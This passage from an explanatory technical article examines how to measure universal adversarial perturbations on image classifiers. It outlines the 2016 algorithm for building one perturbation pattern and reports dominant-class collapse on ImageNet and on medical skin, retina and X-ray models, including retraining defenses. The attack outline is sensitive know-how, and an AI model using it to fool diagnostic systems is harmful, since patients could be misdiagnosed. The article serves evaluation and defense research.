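One solution is to merge classes into groups. If the researcher combines cats and dogs into "animals" in the three-class example, accuracy falls from 95% to 80.3% under attack, instead of from 80% to 23%. Most of the damage is therefore confusion between the two animals. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) uses a related measure, the share of mistakes that stay in the correct broad class. In the example, this share only falls from 75% to 74% under attack, although mistakes become almost four times as common. Both measures depend on the choice of groups, which the researcher should fix before seeing the results.

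A list of the most frequent pairs preserves detail that merging removes. In Wei and colleagues' digit matrix, the top five of the 90 possible pairs are 0 to 5, 1 to 8, 4 to 8, 7 to 8 and 8 to 5, which together account for 29% of the successful attacks. Each entry should include the direction, the number of images and the count in the same cell of the clean matrix.

Entropy measures how widely a class's images scatter. If p_j is the share of successful attacks on a class that end in class j, then

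H = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j

and 2^H is the effective number of destinations. It equals 1 if every image goes to the same class and 9 if the images spread evenly over nine. In the one-step digit matrix it is 2.8 for 0s, most of which become 5s, and 5.9 for 6s. (Wei and colleagues report an entropy too, but theirs describes the model's output probabilities for a single image.) On ImageNet, 50 images per class can't reach more than 50 destinations, so the measured entropy will be too low for a class whose images scatter widely.

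Jin and colleagues use the spectral norm of the matrix of error rates, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The norm is useful in training because it helps limit the error of the worst class. It is about 0.82 for the attacked three-class example. Most readers would learn more from the worst class's error rate, which is 87%, because the spectral norm isn't a share of images.

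Entropy is more informative when calculated for both the individual rows and the column totals. If most images of each class receive the same wrong label, and that label differs between classes, as when cats are labelled as dogs and dogs as cats, the rows have low entropy but the column totals have high entropy. If images from all classes receive the same few labels, both are low.

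## Universal perturbations and the collapse into a few classes

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern, v, that an attacker adds to every image. The attacker computes it in advance and can then attack a new photograph without running the model on it. The pattern often pushes images of many different classes into the same few wrong ones, known as dominant classes. The fooling rate then depends heavily on how many images the model put in those classes before the attack.

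### Building one pattern from many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and a set of sample images, and goes through the images one at a time:

1. Run the model on x + v. If the prediction already differs from the clean prediction f(x), go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to look for the smallest extra change Δv that makes f(x + v + Δv) ≠ f(x).
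3. Add Δv to v.
4. If v is now over the budget, replace it with the nearest pattern that is within it. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each entry. For an L2 budget, it means shrinking the whole pattern.

Each addition moves every image, including those whose predictions earlier steps had already changed, so the algorithm may need several passes. It stops when the fooling rate on the sample images reaches a chosen target.

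Both the goal in step 2 and the stopping rule use clean predictions. The algorithm never needs a true label, so an attacker could run it on unlabelled photographs.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class. They limited each pattern to an L∞ norm of 10 or an L2 norm of 2,000, in either case about 4% of a typical image's norm. They measured the fooling rate on the 50,000 validation images.

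| Network | L2 budget | L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

Random patterns with an L2 norm of 2,000, added to the images as a control, changed only 10% of CaffeNet's predictions, compared with about 85% for the universal pattern, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size. The smallest perturbations that fool the network on different images tend to point in related directions. A random pattern built from the 100 most common of these directions changed nearly 38% of predictions.

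The patterns also worked on images and networks that the algorithm had not used. From 500 sample images, fewer than one per class, the algorithm produced a pattern that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. A pattern built for VGG-19 changed more than 53% of every other tested network's predictions.

Later methods have raised the rates. At the same L∞ budget, *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) reports 98.5% for VGG-16 and 95.6% for ResNet-152. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports 98.4% and 92.9%. Ye and colleagues seem to have built and tested their patterns on the same validation images, but this probably made little difference, because patterns built from only 1,000 images scored less than one point lower.

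### Dominant classes

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from class i to class j whenever the pattern caused the network to label most images of class i as j. The graph split into separate clusters, each with most of its arrows pointing to a single class. The algorithm does not require this. They suggested that these dominant classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

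Ye and colleagues measured how far the collapse went with their stronger patterns. DeiT-S and DeiT-B are vision transformers, a newer type of network.

| Network | Fooling rate | Images in the most common class | Images in the five most common classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% | 60.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.5% | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| VGG-16 | 98.5% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 51.2% | 91.6% |
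| ResNet-152 | 95.6% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| DeiT-S | 83.5% | 63.8% | 74.1% |
| DeiT-B | 85.6% | 79.3% | 81.1% |

VGG-16 classified 93% of the attacked images as "brain coral", whatever they showed. Brain coral was also the most common prediction for GoogLeNet and VGG-19. But a high fooling rate doesn't always mean that predictions collapse into a few classes. The pattern for AlexNet changed more predictions than the one for GoogLeNet, yet spread the images over many more classes.

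With a thousand classes, a collapse this strong means that few images can be repaired. The five classes VGG-16 predicts most often under attack are the true classes of only 0.5% of the validation images. Even if the model classified all of those correctly, along with the 4% of images it assigns to other classes, its accuracy under attack would be about 4.6%. The error rate is therefore at least 95.4%, close to the fooling rate.

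A linear classifier shows why one pattern tends to push images in one direction. In the ten-number example, the attack added 5 to the score. The same pattern would add 5 to any other input's score, so it could move inputs only from class 0 to class 1. With more classes, a pattern adds the same amount to a given class's score for every image, so it can't move some images from A to B and others from B to A. If it raises one class's score by enough, the classifier assigns every image to that class.

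Universal patterns seem to affect deep networks in a similar way, even though these networks aren't linear. When Ye and colleagues gave each of nine networks its own pattern as an input, with no photograph underneath, the network always predicted the dominant class. The pattern itself seems to contain enough evidence for that class to outweigh the photograph.

The collapse also appears in a smaller experiment. Radji (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, repeated the 2016 experiment on a network with 20 classes and 75% clean accuracy. The perturbation reached a fooling rate of 56% on the 1,000 images used to build it. The network again assigned many more perturbed images to some classes than to others, and its predictions often changed within a broad group, such as from cat to dog.

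### Three medical tasks and seven networks

With only a few classes, a collapse has a much greater effect on the fooling rate. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, studied three diagnostic tasks:

| Task | Classes | Test images | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, from photographs | 7 | 3,015, very unequal classes | 87.3% |
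| Retinal disease, from cross-sectional scans | 4 | 840 per class | 95.8% |
| Pneumonia, from chest X-rays | 2 | 270 per class | 98.4% |

For each task, they fine-tuned seven types of network pretrained on ImageNet on the medical images. They built the patterns from the training images with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version of the 2016 algorithm, replacing DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which is quicker. The budget was 4% of an average image's norm for skin lesions and X-rays and 6% for retinal scans, or roughly 9, 10 and 15 respectively in L∞ norm on the 0-to-255 scale.

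Their fooling rates compare attacked predictions with clean predictions:

| Network | Skin, L2 | Skin, L∞ | Retina, L2 | Retina, L∞ | X-ray, L2 | X-ray, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 81.7% | 79.8% |
| VGG-16 | 87.6% | 86.4% | 72.4% | 74.9% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| VGG-19 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 72.8% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 87.9% | 71.2% | 74.8% | 72.6% | 73.0% |
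| Inception ResNet v2 | 94.5% | 90.3% | 69.6% | 74.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.8% | 82.9% | 68.8% | 73.0% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-169 | 93.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% | 72.3% | 67.6% | 71.3% |

Random patterns of the same size, used as controls, changed 3.5% to 16.7% of the predictions for skin lesions, 0.2% to 5.4% for retinal scans and 2.2% to 7.4% for X-rays. Patterns built for Inception v3 in the L2 norm changed about 45% of the other networks' predictions for skin lesions, far more than random noise did, but only about 2% for retinal scans, hardly more than noise.

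Hirano and colleagues also published confusion matrices, with true classes as rows, that show how each network classified the perturbed images. Inception v3 assigned most retinal scans to choroidal neovascularization, an abnormal growth of blood vessels, and most skin lesions to either actinic keratosis or dermatofibroma. The dominant classes varied by network, with ResNet-50 assigning most retinal scans to diabetic macular edema and VGG-16 assigning most skin lesions to benign keratosis.

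### When every image goes to one class

Suppose an attack sends every image to class j. The prediction changes for every image except those that the model had already put in j. If c_j is the share of clean images that the model puts in class j, then

Fooling rate = 1 − c_j

The attacked prediction is correct only for images that really belong to j. If t_j is their share of the test set, then

Error rate under attack = 1 − t_j

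In a balanced test set with K classes, t_j is exactly 1/K. For an accurate model, c_j is also close to 1/K, so both rates are about 1 − 1/K, or 50% for two classes, 75% for four and 99.9% for a thousand.

The retinal results fit this well. With four balanced classes, a complete collapse would give a fooling rate of about 75%, and the seven networks' L∞ fooling rates range from 72.3% to 74.9%. These rates alone don't prove a collapse, because an attack that scattered three quarters of the images evenly over the wrong classes would give the same figure. However, the confusion matrices show that most images went to one class.

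For the two X-ray classes, the formula gives 50%, and the VGG networks' fooling rates were between 49.3% and 50.0%. Under the L2 attack, VGG-16 classified most X-rays as pneumonia (a fooling rate of 49.8%), while VGG-19 classified most as normal (49.3%). Although the rates are almost the same, VGG-16's errors would lead to healthy people being treated, while VGG-19 would miss most cases of pneumonia.

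The formula also affects comparisons between networks. The VGG networks look more robust than the others on X-rays, and Hirano and colleagues suggest that their shallower design may help. But a network with a fooling rate of only 50% is still useless if it gives nearly every X-ray the same diagnosis.

The fooling rate for a single class can also mislead. In a complete collapse, it is 0% for images the model had already put in the dominant class and 100% for all others. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that some ImageNet classes are inherently harder to misclassify with universal perturbations. Before concluding that a class is robust, a researcher should check whether the attack is making the model put other images in that class.

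### Swapped X-rays

Inception v3's fooling rate on X-rays was 81.7%, which is too high for a collapse into one of two balanced classes. The pattern must have changed many answers from normal to pneumonia and many others from pneumonia to normal, which no single pattern can do to a linear classifier.

The accuracy under attack can be worked out approximately from the published figures. Clean accuracy was 97.6%, so the model initially misclassified 2.4% of the images. With only two classes, changing a wrong answer always corrects it. If the attack repaired a share r of all the images, it broke 81.7% − r, so

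Accuracy under attack = 97.6% − (81.7% − r) + r = 15.9% + 2r

Since r is between 0 and 2.4%, accuracy was between 15.9% and 20.7%. The two classes, normal and pneumonia, are the same size, so accuracy within either one was at most 41.4%, which means the model misclassified more than half of the X-rays in each class.

This is much worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. The attacked images also still contained information about the diagnosis, since anyone who knew about the attack could reverse every answer and be right at least 79% of the time. After a complete collapse, reversing the answers would still leave accuracy at 50%.

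### Rare classes as destinations

Two thirds of the images in the skin-lesion test set show melanocytic nevi, or ordinary moles, so the formula gives very different fooling rates for different destination classes. The figures below assume that the model's clean predictions occur in the same proportions as the true classes.

| Destination | Test images in the class | Fooling rate if every image went there |
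|---|---|---|
| Melanocytic nevus | 2,016 | 33% |
| Melanoma | 335 | 89% |
| Benign keratosis | 335 | 89% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 144 | 95% |
| Actinic keratosis | 98 | 97% |
| Vascular lesion | 48 | 98% |
| Dermatofibroma | 39 | 99% |

The algorithm is designed to change as many predictions as possible, and it can change more by sending images to a class that few images are already in. Hirano and colleagues suggest that this is why Inception v3's dominant classes were actinic keratosis and dermatofibroma, both of which are rare.

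In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) found further evidence by attacking the same medical networks with patterns built from everyday photographs, which an attacker can get without patient data. The X-ray networks classified about 80% of these photographs as pneumonia, so "normal" was the rarer prediction, and it became the dominant class under attack. By the formula, sending every image to "normal" would give a fooling rate of about 80% on the photographs but 50% on the balanced X-rays. The measured rate on X-rays did level off at about 50%.

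Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. When Minagi and colleagues built patterns from the skin images with different attack settings, Inception v3's dominant classes were melanoma and benign keratosis, the two most common classes after nevi. Vascular lesions are the second-rarest class but were not dominant in any of either study's reported results. Class imbalance strongly steers the algorithm away from nevi, but the other six classes differ by only ten points, so which of them dominates probably depends on the network and the attack settings.

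A collapse into nevi would be the most dangerous. If the model classified every lesion as a nevus, it would miss every melanoma, yet the fooling rate would be only 33% and accuracy would still be 67%. An attacker can come close to this by targeting that class. Hirano and colleagues built a targeted universal pattern, half the size of the non-targeted one, that made Inception v3 classify 93.3% of the lesions as nevi. With a random pattern of the same size, the figure was 65.6%, mainly because most of the images were nevi. Weng and colleagues exclude images of the target class from the targeted success rate, which removes most of this baseline.

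### Retraining against the patterns

Hirano and colleagues then tried to make the Inception v3 networks more robust. They built ten universal patterns against a network, added them at random to half of its training images, and trained it for five more passes through the data. They repeated this procedure five times, and after each round they built a new pattern against the retrained network and measured the pattern's fooling rate. The retraining did not affect accuracy on clean images.

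| Task | Fooling rate before | After five rounds | Where the attacked images went after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 70.2% | 13.1% | about 40% of normal retinas to diabetic macular edema |
| X-ray | 81.7% | 46.7% | most images to normal |
| Skin | 92.2% | 82.1% | most images to melanoma |

The attack still changed only 13.1% of predictions on the retinal test set, but roughly three quarters of those changes were in normal scans. It changed the predictions for 40% of the 840 normal scans, which is about 336 of the roughly 440 changed predictions. In the other three classes, it changed about 4% on average. A clinic using this network would therefore still face many false alarms under attack.

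On X-rays, the fooling rate fell by 35 points to 46.7%, but that is still close to the 50% expected from a complete collapse. The earlier pattern had swapped the two diagnoses, while the new one made the network classify most images as normal. By the same calculation as before, accuracy under attack rose from at most 20.7% to between 51% and 56%, if clean accuracy stayed at 97.6%. This improvement may have done little for patients with pneumonia. If the network classified every normal X-ray correctly, it would have detected only 2% to 11% of the pneumonia cases.

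Even the small improvement on skin lesions is doubtful. The dominant class changed from round to round, with actinic keratosis in the third, benign keratosis in the fourth and melanoma in the fifth. Classifying every image as actinic keratosis gives a fooling rate of 97%, while classifying every image as melanoma gives 89%. Much of the ten-point fall could therefore have come from the change in dominant class, without the network becoming harder to attack.

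Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found similar limits on ImageNet, using much the same procedure on VGG-F. The first round lowered the fooling rate from 93.7% to 76.2%, but it rose to 80.0% after the second. With a thousand classes, a change of dominant class could hardly explain a 17-point fall, so the network probably did become somewhat more robust.

### Recent studies

Recent papers on universal perturbations still tend to report either the fooling rate or accuracy, but not both. Zhang and colleagues report the fooling rate, and use the clean predictions as labels when building their perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) reports accuracy, which universal perturbations cut from 76.1% to about 38% on an ordinary ImageNet network. The fooling rate could have been anywhere from 38% to 86%, so these results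 can't be compared with those of Zhang and colleagues.

*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports accuracy, for attacks on large models that analyse microscope images of tissue. One pattern reduced a model's accuracy on nine types of tissue from 97.37% to 12.27%. Because clean accuracy was so high, the fooling rate must have been between 85% and 90%. But accuracy can't show whether the images collapsed into one class. With nine balanced classes, it would be 11.1% whether the model put every image in the same class or chose classes at random.

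Wang and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions did not collapse into a single wrong class, because its output probabilities were spread over several. They also found that smooth muscle was harder to attack than other tissue, which they attribute to its uniform texture. Alternatively, the pattern may have pushed other tissue towards "smooth muscle", which would have left images of smooth muscle correctly classified. Counting how many attacked images the model assigned to each class would help to decide between these explanations.

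The same check works for any attack, universal or not. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an attack on a classifier of chest images with three classes: normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. The published percentages and counts imply 50 images per class. Under attack, the predictions partially collapsed into other pneumonia, which the model assigned to 72 of the 150 images, compared with at most 56 before. Accuracy fell from 89% to 61%, and 37 of the 58 mistakes under attack were normal or COVID-19 images classified as other pneumonia.

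*Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, a 2026 paper on network traffic, defines two success rates that correspond to the fooling rate and the conditional success rate. Even together, these rates don't show which class a universal perturbation pushes predictions into. If the model gave all the balanced X-rays the same label, both rates would be about 50%, whether that label was healthy or ill.
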